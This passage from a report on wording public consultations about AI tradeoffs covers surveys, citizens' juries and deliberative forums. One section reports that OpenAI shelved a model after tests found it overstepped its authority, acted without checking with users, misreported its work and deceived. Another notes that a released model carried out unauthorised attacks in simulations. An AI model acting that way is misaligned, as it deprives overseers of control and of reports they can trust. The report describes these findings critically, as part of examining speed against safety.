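The third reason is that the effects of a choice can change over time. An update that makes a system more accurate on average may introduce mistakes in cases where doctors had learned to trust it, and the doctors may then perform worse. Accepting a slightly less accurate update can avoid this. A sacrifice meant to help a group can also harm it later. If a bank makes its lending more equal by approving people who are unlikely to be able to repay, some will default and damage their credit records, which could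 leave their group worse off than before.

Values can still conflict. Fazelpour accepts that looking at the whole process often reveals new conflicts. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch mistakes, for example, has to pay for their time. His argument is most useful as a reason to reword questions. Respondents who are asked "How much accuracy should a hospital give up for an explanation?" have to guess what accuracy and explanations would each do for patients. Organisers could instead tell them how many patients would get the right treatment, and what the others could find out about what went wrong. If these outcomes don't conflict, organisers don't need to ask people to make a sacrifice.

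### Speed and safety at OpenAI

As AI advances, safety can also require giving up more. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes expectations that the model would be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release it.

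Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on why OpenAI shelved the model. The new model was less prone to laziness, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority or for telling users what work it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it did more than users asked without checking with them. The tests also found more deception than in the previous model. A model that misreports its actions is also a doubtful source of explanations for them.

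Greater capability had therefore not removed the choice between releasing a model quickly and making sure it was safe. One likely reason is that a model that can do more without help can also do more harm when it oversteps. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published four weeks before the cancellation, that Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards at that level.

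Those safeguards take time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the summer the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though the figure varied. With a fixed supply of computers, monitoring at that rate reduces the amount of monitored work a company can do by about 17%. The conflict between speed and safety therefore depends partly on how much computing power is available and partly on engineering.

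OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so that safeguards can improve as fast as capabilities. If that happens, safety may take less time than it does now. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in this forecast, and it is also considering safeguards that could slow its own work. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue certain kinds of training on their most advanced models.

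OpenAI released a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Someone who had predicted in September that OpenAI would soon have a newer model it was willing to release would have been right, but the company still had to decide what to do in the meantime. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users reacted to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

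One cancelled release is limited evidence about the conflict in general, because OpenAI applied its own standards and another company might have released the model. A release also does not show that a model is safe. According to Jackson, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A witness who says the next model will be both faster to release and safer should therefore explain who will judge its safety, and whether a more capable model will have to pass harder tests.

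### An advance that did arrive

People who expect science to remove a conflict are sometimes right. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, which makes them valuable for medical research, but obtaining them usually meant destroying human embryos. Many people cared about both embryos and patients. In 2005, the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president, discussed several possible ways to get similar cells without destroying embryos. One was to turn ordinary adult cells back into cells like those of an embryo.

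In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi reprogrammed mouse cells to have much the same abilities as embryonic stem cells. The next year, Yamanaka's group in Japan and James Thomson's in the United States did the same with human cells, so researchers could now make such cells from a patient's skin. Some research on embryos continued, partly because scientists still needed embryonic cells for comparison, but much of the work no longer required a choice between doing the research and protecting embryos.

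This conflict came from the limits of engineering, since nobody had proved that such stem cells could come only from embryos, and skin, the alternative source, isn't scarce. Even so, a careful expert in 2005 could have described the research under way but not promised that it would succeed within two years. A person who refused to choose that year because science would find another way was largely right, but their answer did not show how they weighed embryos against patients. It would be a mistake to treat this success as typical, since people remember the advances that arrived better than those that didn't.

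### Questions for technical witnesses

Organisers can put these questions to experts before they write a tradeoff question, ideally to several experts who disagree:

- What prevents us from having both things today: a proof, a shortage or the limits of current methods?
- Which existing option comes closest to offering both, and what does it cost?
- If there is a proof, what does it assume, and how large would the conflict be if predictions became much better?
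- If there is a shortage, who could reduce it, and how long would that take?
- If current methods are the problem, how likely is a solution within two years, and within ten? What result would make you change your estimate?
- Do the accuracy figures describe the system alone, or the decisions people make with its help? Are they less reliable for some groups than for others?
- How has anyone checked that the system's explanations match what it actually did?
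- Would a more capable system need stronger safeguards, and who would decide whether it had passed?
- Would you or your employer benefit if people believed that this conflict was real, or that it was not?

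## Deciding whether to rule the assumption out

Once technical witnesses have explained what could end a conflict and by when, organisers have to decide whether respondents may assume that this will happen. They can stipulate that system C will never explain its diagnoses, or leave people free to expect explanations within a year. The arguments on each side come mostly from philosophy, climate policy and attempts to put a price on clean air and water. A citizens' jury in Brussels faced the same dispute over AI, but it can't settle the dispute because it had no comparison group whose members were free to reject the organisers' premises.

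### Votes that answer different questions

Without a stipulation, organisers may add up votes from people who answered different questions. Suppose 100 people choose between systems A and C. Forty of them care enough about accuracy to choose C whatever they expect. The other 60, like Owen, choose A if they accept the question as described and C if they expect good explanations soon. If 12 of the 60 expect good explanations soon, C gets 52 votes. If 30 do, it gets 70.

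Suppose the first result came from pensioners and the second from students. A newspaper would probably report that students care more about accuracy, although the two groups have identical priorities and differ only in what they expect from engineers. A bigger sample would only make this mistaken conclusion look more certain. If everyone accepted a stipulation ruling the assumption out, C would get 40 votes in each group.

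Some people would not accept the stipulation, though, just as Shou and Song's participants doubted outcomes that the text stated as certain. If an organiser forbids Owen to mention future explanations, he may still vote for C without the organiser learning why. A stipulation therefore helps only if organisers also check whether people believed it.

### Choosing before the advance arrives

Patients have to live with the system that the hospital buys now, whatever its successor can do. Suppose the hospital signs a ten-year contract and C's explanations arrive at some point during it. Compared with A, each year of waiting costs Owen 0.52, and each year afterwards gains him only 0.02. If the explanations arrive after t years, C is the better purchase only if

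0.52t < 0.02(10 − t)

which means that t has to be below 0.37, or between four and five months. Owen may be right that explanations are coming and still be wrong to vote for C.

People with other priorities can wait longer for the explanations. Someone who gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 values A at 0.85, C without explanations at 0.57 and C with them at 0.93. For this person, C is the better purchase if the explanations arrive within about 2.2 years, and a rule against assuming any advance would exclude a sensible forecast. The date of the decision is therefore a reason to be exact about timing rather than to ban all forecasts. If the hospital could rent A for a year and then choose again, Owen could vote for A and still hope to get C later.

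### Promised technology as a reason for delay

People who want to rule out assumed advances can also point to climate policy. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson argue that promised technologies have repeatedly helped governments put off cutting greenhouse gas emissions. They divide international policy since about 1990 into five phases. The table follows McLaren's shorter account, *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises* (2020).

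| How negotiators framed the goal | Technologies that experts and politicians hoped for |
|---|---|
| Stable levels of greenhouse gases (Rio, 1992) | Nuclear power |
| Percentage cuts in emissions (Kyoto, 1997) | Cleaner fuels, and capturing carbon at fossil fuel power stations |
| A limit on carbon dioxide in the air (Copenhagen, 2009) | Burning plants for energy and capturing the carbon |
| A total budget for emissions (Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012) | Removing carbon from the air to balance remaining emissions |
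| A limit on temperature (Paris, 2015) | Removing more carbon after overshooting the limit, and reflecting sunlight |

The delay came partly from the way modellers compared costs. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a target and discounted future spending, counting a dollar spent later as less than a dollar spent today. In a hypothetical example, avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $100 now and removing a tonne in 30 years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the removal costs 200/1.05³⁰, or about $46 in today's money. Waiting is then cheaper, provided that the removal technology exists in 30 years.

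McLaren describes how this worked with carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations for storage underground. Including carbon capture in the models made it look cheaper to keep burning coal and gas for a while. It also helped to justify new power stations that were supposedly ready for the equipment, but companies installed very little of it. As emissions kept rising, carbon capture went from a way to save money to something the vast majority of scenarios for cutting emissions relied on.

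McLaren and Markusson call such proposals "technologies of prevarication," but they don't accuse everyone involved of stalling. Scientists can make a promise in good faith, and the delay it causes may be clear only in hindsight.

This is an interpretation of history, with national examples mainly from the UK. Nobody can know what would have happened without the promises, and governments had other reasons to avoid costly and unpopular cuts. When people in experiments learned about removing carbon or reflecting sunlight, their willingness to cut emissions fell in some studies, rose in others, and hardly changed in still others.

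Owen also has much less influence than a climate minister. His expectation could cause a delay only if an organiser reported his vote as support for an opaque system. If enough hospitals then bought C because of votes like his, its maker would have less reason to pay for the explanations he expected.

McLaren and Markusson suggest a milder remedy than banning optimism. They want modellers to show the risk that a technology will disappoint, and they see a use for scenarios that avoid overshooting a target instead of relying on repairing the damage later. Organisers could do something similar by asking what people would choose if the explanations never became available.

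### The least convenient possible world

Philosophers often stipulate facts, and some get impatient with people who dispute them. In *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical*, TimS (2012) imagines that Bob burns down a house with Charlie inside, sincerely believing that salt thrown over his shoulder will keep everyone safe. Under the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal laws, a person kills knowingly only if they are aware that death is practically certain to result, so Bob did not kill Charlie knowingly. A student who objects that no jury would believe Bob is right, but that objection is about how courts establish what someone was thinking, and the example is meant to explain what "knowingly" means.

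LessWrong Wiki's *Least convenient possible world*, from a discussion site about reasoning, describes a related technique in which people assume that every circumstance favours the idea they are arguing against. In the usual example, a doctor could kill a healthy traveller and use his organs to save ten patients. Someone who objects that the organs might not be compatible has to suppose that they are, and then say whether the killing would be wrong.

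For Owen, the least convenient world is one in which C never explains anything. His choice in that world would show whether the forecast was his real reason for voting for C. The exercise also removes a motive for wishful thinking, because he can no longer avoid the choice by believing in the advance.

Econlib (2014), an economics site, defends people who refuse to answer hypothetical questions. Asked where they would buy steak if they could use only shops whose names begin with Q, most people would reply that this will never happen. Planning for an unlikely situation takes about as much effort as planning for a likely one, but the plan is less useful. A respondent who is sure that C will soon explain itself may feel the same way about a question in which it never does. That helps to explain why people might brush off such a question in a two-minute poll. It is a weaker excuse for jurors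 paid to think for several days, especially when the situation they consider remote is the present one.

People can also answer without endorsing the premise. Alignment Forum's *Least Convenient Possible World* advises accepting that the argument is valid and disputing whether it applies to the real world if the imagined world is all but impossible. Owen could say that he would choose A if C stayed as it is, but that he doesn't expect it to. The organisers would then have both his priority and his forecast. They would still have to find out how likely C is to stay the same, because a solution to an imagined case is useful only if it also solves the original problem (PhilGoetz, 2009, *A note on hypotheticals*).

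Some readers of *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* replied that people often build a hypothetical to win an argument, so anyone who accepts its terms has already lost. TimS agreed that changing the subject is sometimes right and asked only that people notice when they do it and justify it.

### Premises written in Brussels

The organisers of a consultation can also build assumptions into a question, even when they mean well. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) criticise a citizens' jury they helped run in Brussels. The jury discussed an AI system that would decide which households get electricity during a brownout, when there isn't enough for everyone. The organisers had assumed a technical advance, since nobody had built this system and it had no data, algorithm or plan for its use.

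The organisers advertised online and in the street, found 100 candidates and used an algorithm to select a balanced group of 20. They paid people to attend three eight-hour weekend sessions, but only 14 came to the first, 12 to the second and nine to the last.

A computer scientist and a legal scholar gave evidence, and the jurors took home a folder of background reading. Members of energy-sharing groups could in principle also have been witnesses, but Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that they left them out, partly for practical reasons and partly because of their own assumptions about who counts as an expert. In the third session, jurors wrote short stories about a good or bad future with the system, and the organisers illustrated the stories with an AI image generator.

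The organisers used an approach called guidance ethics, in which people discuss how to introduce a technology into society. This approach leaves no room to ask whether anyone should use the technology at all. The organisers also told the facilitators in advance to discourage that question, because they were working on a research project about AI. One juror complained in a questionnaire that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary" or desirable.

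Jurors repeatedly asked how the system would work, what data it would use and how it would reach decisions. The organisers had no definite answers. In one exercise, jurors also had to choose which of two types of household should get electricity, with few details about either. They argued about solidarity, vulnerability and equity. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concluded from this discussion that some ethical dilemmas may be too complex for an AI system to resolve.

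The jury produced seven principles, including that the system must guarantee everyone's basic needs, redistribute electricity in favour of disadvantaged people, and let users object to its decisions. Pop Stefanija and Heyman found it ironic that the list resembled the abstract principles that experts write without consulting the public.

The principles also leave hard cases unresolved. To protect someone who depends on a breathing machine, the system would need a record of the machine. The jury's privacy principle restricts data collection only where the system can work properly without the data, so it would probably allow this. But it doesn't specify how much medical information thousands of households should hand over to protect a few people.

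The Brussels jury provides a good argument against one kind of constraint, discouraging jurors from asking whether to use AI at all. That is a value judgment the jurors were able to make, unlike an estimate of a system's error rate, so the organisers decided part of what they might have asked the jury to decide. But the choice between households was one of the most constrained parts of the process, and it led jurors to discuss their values in earnest.

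Only nine people finished, and one complaint doesn't show how many jurors minded the restriction. If jurors who objected were more likely to leave, the final principles would understate the objection.

Leaving the facts open wouldn't make a consultation neutral either, because jurors who get no figures from the organisers will use figures from somewhere else, perhaps from the company that sells the system. Organisers can reduce their influence by asking experts who disagree to write the facts together and by including the option of using no AI.

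### Values that take shape during the questioning

People who argue for a stipulation usually assume that Owen already has a value weight and that the right question will reveal it. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) describes this assumption as an article of faith among people who study such judgments. On this view, people have fairly well-defined opinions that a careful questioner can measure without changing. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) argue instead that people can't know what they want in every possible situation and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values.

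Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, apply this idea to surveys of what people would pay to protect the environment. They describe a 1979 experiment in which people compared deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, set at $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, the first group rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 times the standard loss, or $910,000, and the second rated it at 0.89 times, or $8,900. The two groups agreed closely on how the causes compared with one another, but the dollar values depended almost entirely on the figure in the question.

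In other experiments, people would pay more for improvements to products like cameras and video recorders than for cleaner air when they considered each separately, but they favoured cleaner air when they compared the two directly. Gregory and colleagues conclude that survey designers should work like architects building something defensible rather than archaeologists uncovering what is already there.

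If they are right, a stipulation can't simply uncover Owen's priorities. Reading that C will never explain itself might make him dwell on unexplained diagnoses and give explanation more weight than he otherwise would. But an open question would also influence him, perhaps by making him think mostly about future inventions and little about what he values. If people construct their values, there is reason to be cautious about any single answer, with or without a stipulation.

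Gregory and colleagues propose a more structured method. Small groups of affected people list what matters to them about a decision, experts supply the facts, and the groups judge how important each item is. An analyst then checks their answers for consistency. For example, if a group rates one improvement as twice as good as a second, and the second as four times as good as a third, it should rate the first as eight times as good as the third. Participants don't have to master the science, so their values depend less on their own technical forecasts. The method would involve fewer than 100 people, giving up breadth for depth, so it is better suited to a citizens' jury than to a poll.

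Even this may not produce a clear answer. *Value Uncertainty and Value Instability* points out that two people can agree on all the known facts and still be unsure about their goals and values. Someone in that position might say technology will solve the problem because they don't know what they want. Forbidding that answer would force them to vote, but they still wouldn't have a priority. The format may be part of the difficulty. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) argues that direct questions and answers are poorly suited to ethical values, and discusses indirect and narrative methods. The Brussels jurors' stories about the future were one attempt at a narrative method.

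### Good forecasts and false choices

Respondents may have good reasons to expect an advance, and some turn out to be right, as happened with embryonic stem cells. Organisers who exclude such forecasts may recommend a ten-year policy for a problem that lasts two years.

But they can ask how likely the advance is in a separate question from the one about values, or get an estimate from technical witnesses, who will usually know more about it. Laypeople may know more about what an advance would achieve where they live, as the Cambridgeshire residents did about council housing.

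Other respondents refuse a choice because they think someone could have avoided it. Gregory and colleagues cite a survey in which 35% of people either refused to say what they would pay for cleaner air or said they would pay nothing, although their answers on other scales showed that they valued it highly. Gregory and colleagues suspect that many people who refuse such questions do so because they deny responsibility for paying. The researchers consider refusal appropriate when a factory has polluted a lake, since people already had a right to clean water. They would ask people how valuable the lake is and leave voters or courts to decide who pays.

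The Cambridgeshire participants who refused to accept tight budgets were making a similar judgment about responsibility, which a forced choice between jobs and services would have hidden. TimS's rule that people should notice and justify a change of subject is a fair test of such answers. Someone who proposes that doctors check every one of C's diagnoses should be able to say roughly how many doctors this would take and who would pay them. If the proposal is workable, the organisers have learned that their question was wrong. If it isn't, they can still ask the person to choose.

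### Between forbidding and allowing

Organisers can stipulate only the facts that no technical advance will change before the decision. These include mathematical limits, such as the conflict between two definitions of fairness, and the products that a hospital can buy on the day it decides. Respondents have less reason to resist the stipulation because it is true, and they can still say what they expect to happen later. This approach suits a purchase or other decision with a firm date. It is less suitable for a policy that will last many years, because the facts may be out of date long before the policy ends.

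For a lasting policy, conditional questions are more useful. Organisers ask what people would choose if explanations arrive and what they would choose if none do. Owen would choose C in the first case and A in the second, while Marta would choose C in both, a difference that didn't show in their original votes. A hospital could turn Owen's answers into a rule to use A until C's explanations pass an agreed test. However, conditional questions take longer, and mentioning an advance may make it seem more likely.

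If a consultation is meant to help decide whether a plan goes ahead, organisers should record objections beside the forced answer. Jurors choose an option, say whether they accept that the choice is necessary, and explain why if they don't. This preserves the judgment of someone who thinks the government should spend more or that nobody should build the system. The main risk is that officials will read the vote and skip the objections, so organisers should publish both together.

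Telling people not to assume any technical advances is most useful in research. A psychologist comparing the priorities of pensioners and students needs both groups to answer the same question. The instruction can be unrealistic without misleading a hospital, because the psychologist isn't advising one on what to buy, but the psychologist does need to check whether participants accepted it.

Organisers can also combine these approaches. In Brussels, they could have asked whether the city should use AI to share out electricity at all. They could then have asked everyone, including those who said no, which households the system should supply first if the city used it anyway.

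## Writing the question and running the session

Once organisers have decided which assumptions to rule out, they have to put that decision into words. Economists have tested many ways of wording hypothetical questions to stop people from overstating what they would pay, mostly in surveys about food, forests, clean energy and the like. Their results may not apply to people who assume a technical advance. The evidence on deliberation comes from three forums about AI that Meta and Stanford University ran, which were not designed to study such assumptions either.

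### Setting out the choice

Organisers should first specify the date of the decision and how long it will last. If a survey asks only whether hospitals should prefer accurate or explainable systems, one respondent may think of next month and another of 2040. Suppose the question says instead that a hospital chooses in March 2027 and has to keep its choice for five years. Owen could then accept a wait of about ten weeks for system C's explanations, half as long as under a ten-year contract. A respondent who knows the dates can at least see that explanations expected "soon" may still arrive too late.

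The next step is to describe what each option delivers. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2016) advises survey designers to describe the present situation, the proposed change and how it would come about, and to check that respondents believe all three. It also advises against words like "high" and "low" unless respondents know exactly what they mean. "Right for 95 of every 100 patients" is therefore better than "highly accurate." If trials put the figure between 92 and 97, organisers should give the range, because knowing about a risk may change what people want.

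Respondents also need to know why C can't explain itself. If they read only that it gives no explanation, they may assume its maker hasn't bothered to add one. A sentence about the cause makes this less likely, but it should be limited to what the technical witnesses can support. They can probably vouch that no method has yet passed an independent test, but not that none ever will.

Organisers should name the people who checked these facts and say who employs them. Ideally, the checkers should be experts who disagree about which system to buy. If the only source is the company that sells C, respondents have a good reason to substitute their own figures. Cameron and colleagues found this kind of substitution, called scenario adjustment, in their health survey.

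Even then, laypeople may not read a description as experts do. Johnston and colleagues recommend at least four to six focus groups for most surveys, and more for unfamiliar subjects, which include most questions about AI. Individual interviews may be better at catching assumed advances, because in a group one confident remark about progress can influence what others say. If a test participant says "surely they'll have fixed that by then," organisers know which sentence to rewrite. Participants should come from the population that will answer the final survey, since a class of computer science students might read the question differently.

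### Allowing "neither" and "both"

In 1993, an expert panel advising the US government recommended that surveys of this kind let people decline to choose. Johnston and colleagues no longer think this is always necessary. People may decline because they need more time, have no opinion or don't understand the question, but also because they want to avoid the effort of deciding. When researchers removed the option to decline from yes-or-no questions about paying for a programme, people who would have used it generally voted no, so the results were similar.

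That finding is less helpful for a choice between A and C, because neither is equivalent to "no." The closest equivalent is to let doctors diagnose strokes without either system. If the hospital could do that, organisers should include it as a third option and describe its accuracy as carefully as theirs.

Many respondents would answer "both" if they could, and some will feel tricked if they can't. Some economists have let respondents say that they support a programme but would not pay for it. An AI survey could similarly offer the answer "I think the hospital should wait for a system that does both," then ask everyone who picks it which system they would choose if the hospital couldn't wait.

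### Asking what people expect

A question about expectations needs a specific event, a date and a probability. "Will AI become explainable?" is too vague, because a person could say yes while thinking of 2060, or of a chatbot that gives plausible but false reasons. A better question is "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that C's explanations will pass an independent accuracy test by March 2028?"

If this question comes before the choice, it may put the idea of an advance into people's heads. Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that even subtle differences in earlier questions can affect later choices. If the question comes after the choice, people may adjust their estimates to justify their vote.

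A large survey can ask half the respondents the probability question before they choose an option and the other half afterwards. If C gets more votes from people who answered the probability question first, the question probably made the advance seem more likely. If C's supporters give higher estimates when asked afterwards, some of them are probably justifying their choice. With 1,000 respondents, though, the difference in votes between the halves would need to be about six percentage points to stand out from chance. A citizens' jury is far too small for this comparison, so its organisers could have jurors write down their estimates privately before any discussion and again at the end.

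### One question in four versions

All four versions below begin with the same description, which uses the invented figures from the British juries:

> On 1 March 2027, a hospital will choose a computer system to help its doctors diagnose strokes. It must keep that system until 1 March 2032. System A gives the right diagnosis for 75 of every 100 patients and explains each diagnosis in full. System C gives the right diagnosis for 95 of every 100 patients but can't explain any of them, because nobody has found a reliable way to trace how it combines millions of details in a brain scan. Two specialists checked these facts. They disagree about which system is better, and neither works for a company that sells either system.

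Respondents then read one of these:

- Open: "What should the hospital do, and why?"
- Forced choice: "Suppose that system C will not be able to explain its diagnoses at any time before March 2032. Which system should the hospital choose, A or C?"
- Conditional: "Please answer for two different situations. If system C can't explain its diagnoses at any time before March 2032, which system should the hospital choose? If system C can explain them accurately from the first day, which should it choose?"
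- Choice and belief: "Which system should the hospital choose, A or C? When you chose, how likely did you think it was, from 0 to 100, that system C would be able to explain its diagnoses accurately by June 2027? How likely by March 2032?"

Marta, who gives accuracy a weight of 0.9, and Owen, who gives it 0.4 and expects explanations within weeks, might answer as follows.

| Version | Marta | Owen | Work for the respondent |
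|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "C, it's more accurate" | "C, it's more accurate" | A few sentences |
| Forced choice | C | A, if he accepts the instruction | One choice |
| Conditional | C, then C | A, then C | Two choices, one of which may seem unrealistic |
| Choice and belief | C, 5 and 30 | C, 90 and 95 | One choice and two estimates |

The open version best reveals what organisers have overlooked, such as a third system or a plan to hire more specialists. Some respondents will also mention an assumed advance in their own words, though others, like Owen, may leave it out. The answers take a lot of work to analyse. If two people each spend a minute classifying each of 1,000 answers, they need about 33 hours in total. The open version is therefore most useful in a pilot or at the start of a jury.

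A forced choice is the quickest to answer and the easiest to count. It fails when people disregard the instruction, and organisers can't tell from a vote for C whether this has happened. They can add a question asking whether respondents found the situation believable, but the dilemma experiments showed that people who say yes may still doubt some of the facts. Organisers should also keep the word "suppose" if experts think that explanations could well arrive by 2032. Otherwise they would present a convenient assumption as a fact.

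Only the conditional version shows directly that Owen would switch. However, the choice in its second situation is so easy that almost everyone should pick C, so the answer mainly shows whether people understood the question and trusted its facts. A later arrival date makes the answer more informative because it separates people who weigh accuracy differently. If C could explain itself only from March 2028, Owen should still choose A, while someone who gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 should choose C. Organisers would do best to pick a date that technical witnesses consider realistic.

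Respondents' first answers may also affect their second, because they want to seem consistent or suspect that the organisers expect them to switch. Telling people in advance that they will be given two situations may help. Varying the order may help too.

The choice and belief version identifies votes that are hard to interpret. Owen answered 90, so he may have seen no tradeoff, but his answer doesn't show which system he would have chosen if he had seen one, since a person who cares mostly about accuracy could also answer 90. Organisers could ask everyone who gives a high estimate which system they would choose if the explanations never came. Some people also say 50 when they mean they have no idea, so the survey should accept "I don't know."

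The forced choice is probably best for a poll with room for one answer, and the conditional version is probably best for a poll with room for two. A jury has more time, so it could begin with the open question, collect private estimates, and then vote on both situations.

### Remedies from other surveys

Hypothetical bias is economists' term for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 56 studies of ways to reduce it and concluded that no single method is enough. They recommend matching the method to the cause. In Owen's case, the cause is a sincere expectation of something the question doesn't mention, not exaggeration or a wish to look good, so methods that encourage honesty may do little for him.

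One common method is to show respondents a warning script, known as cheap talk, before they answer. The script explains that people tend to overstate what they would pay in hypothetical surveys, gives possible reasons, and asks respondents to answer as they would in real life. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) combined 67 studies and found that such scripts lowered stated values by about 20% on average. If people say they would pay $20 for something when they would really pay $10, a 20% reduction brings the figure to $16, which is still $6 too high. An earlier analysis, *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), found that the scripts removed 41% of the gap between hypothetical and real spending, close to the 40% in this example.

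The results vary a good deal. According to Haghani and colleagues, a script worked only for people who considered the task easy in one experiment, while in another a script reduced the bias but might have made people's choices less consistent. An AI survey could use a similar script, telling respondents that people often answer such questions by assuming technology will soon solve the problem, and asking them to choose as if C will stay the same until 2032. That might work, or it might suggest the assumption to people who would not otherwise have made it. Organisers could find out by showing the script to half the people in a pilot.

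A simpler method is to remind respondents of their limited budgets and of other goods they might value. *Do Reminders of Substitutes and Budget Constraints Influence Contingent Valuation Estimates?* (Loomis, Gonzalez-Caban and Gregory, 1994) tested this in a survey about protecting old-growth forests in Oregon from fire. Respondents who were reminded of their budgets and of other forests were willing to pay the same average amount as the rest. Penn and Hu (2019) nevertheless found that warning scripts worked better when they included this kind of reminder.

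How often the reminder appears may matter too. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment on new foods in which researchers reminded people before every choice that they could decline to buy anything. This reduced or removed the bias. In a survey on preserving forests, a single reminder had no further effect when added to a warning script. If an AI survey contains ten choices, it may help to repeat "the hospital will have to keep this system until 2032" beside each one.

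Researchers can also tell people that their answers will count. In a 2018 analysis, Penn and Hu estimated that this removed 95% of the gap between hypothetical and real spending. But Haghani and colleagues found that such messages had mixed effects on stated values, even though they made people more confident that a survey would influence policy. In a survey on renewable energy, people who believed their answers would affect policy were willing to pay more, while those who believed they might really have to pay were willing to pay less.

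Johnston and colleagues consider this approach more promising than warning scripts, which stress that a survey is hypothetical and so may lead people to take it less seriously. For an AI consultation, organisers can say who will receive the results and when, as long as what they say is true. They should also make clear who will live with the decision. Otherwise, someone who believes their vote matters might choose C to encourage its maker and think little about the patients who will use it in the meantime.

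Another method is to ask people how certain they are of their choice, and to discount or recode uncertain answers. Penn and Hu found in 2018 that this removed 99% of the gap. However, *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (Penn and Hu, 2023) reports that it can also correct too much, and Haghani and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on how to make the adjustment. Asking about certainty would also miss Owen, who may be completely certain he wants C because he is completely certain it will explain itself. Asking whether he accepted the facts would be more likely to reveal this. Johnston and colleagues recommend such questions, but caution that the answers may partly reflect the choice a person has just made.

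Asking people to swear an oath to answer honestly seems less useful. It made no difference to what they said they would pay in three of the four choice experiments that Haghani and colleagues reviewed, though there may have been no bias to remove.

Giving people more time to think has produced better results. In a study of vaccines, people who could think overnight made fewer inconsistent choices and were willing to pay less. Later health studies found reductions of up to about 40%. But in a study of cash payments to improve hygiene in Africa, the answers of people with extra time were further from what they accepted in practice. Juries that last several days already give people time to think, and a poll could give them some by sending the description a day early.

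### Briefings that put costs beside proposals

In the three Meta and Stanford forums, participants read about the drawbacks of each proposal before they discussed it. The first forum took place over a weekend in October 2023 and was about chatbots. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, while 1,108 others answered the same surveys without deliberating. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. Participants discussed these in small online groups and agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views.

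One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling them. Support fell from 44% to 34% in the United States and from 42% to 30% in Brazil, and it fell in the other two countries too. But US support rose from 67% to 78% for a version in which users would know about this and could delete their history. Participants may have become less willing to give up privacy for a better service. However, the second version offered both privacy and a better service, so support for it doesn't show how much of either they would give up.

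The second forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from Stanford's CDDRL research centre, about 900 people in five countries received background materials and a list of drawbacks and benefits, and considered 19 proposals. Most wanted transparency, and they preferred to choose what an agent remembers rather than accept a default setting.

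The third forum came closest to asking a conditional question. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed what AI glasses should be allowed to record. They rated the same three proposals twice, once for the present and once for a future ten years away in which many people wear such glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the share who supported each proposal.

| Proposal | Now: before and after deliberation | In ten years: before and after deliberation |
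|---|---|---|
| The glasses are always on and decide for themselves when to record | 18% and 16% | 22% and 16% |
| The glasses decide what to record but ask permission first | 41% and 46% | 47% and 41% |
| The glasses record only when the wearer tells them to | 73% and 86% | 74% and 83% |

Expecting a technical advance evidently doesn't always change a person's answer. Many participants expected that in ten years the technology would be better at managing recording by itself, yet after deliberation, support for letting it do so was the same 16% for both periods. Participants also worried about filming strangers without consent, data security and losing control, which more capable glasses would not necessarily solve.

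The comparison is limited because the future version changed how common the glasses were as well as the date, and it left participants to imagine how much the technology would have improved. Some participants may also have changed their minds in opposite directions, which the averages would not show. A stricter conditional question would specify the improvement, for example that the glasses can reliably tell when a bystander objects.

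Participants also rated each proposal separately, so they could support conflicting proposals. After deliberation, 86% wanted the glasses to record only on command, and 46% supported letting the glasses choose what to record and then ask permission. At least 31% must have supported both. Some may have seen the second as an acceptable fallback, but only a forced choice would show which they preferred. Describing drawbacks in a briefing does not by itself make people weigh them when they answer.

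The effect of the briefings is also hard to separate from that of the discussions and the experts. Opposition to always-on glasses rose from 55% to 73%, mostly because fewer people were undecided or neutral. However, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives also rose, from 38% to 47%, so reading about drawbacks did not turn them against AI in general.

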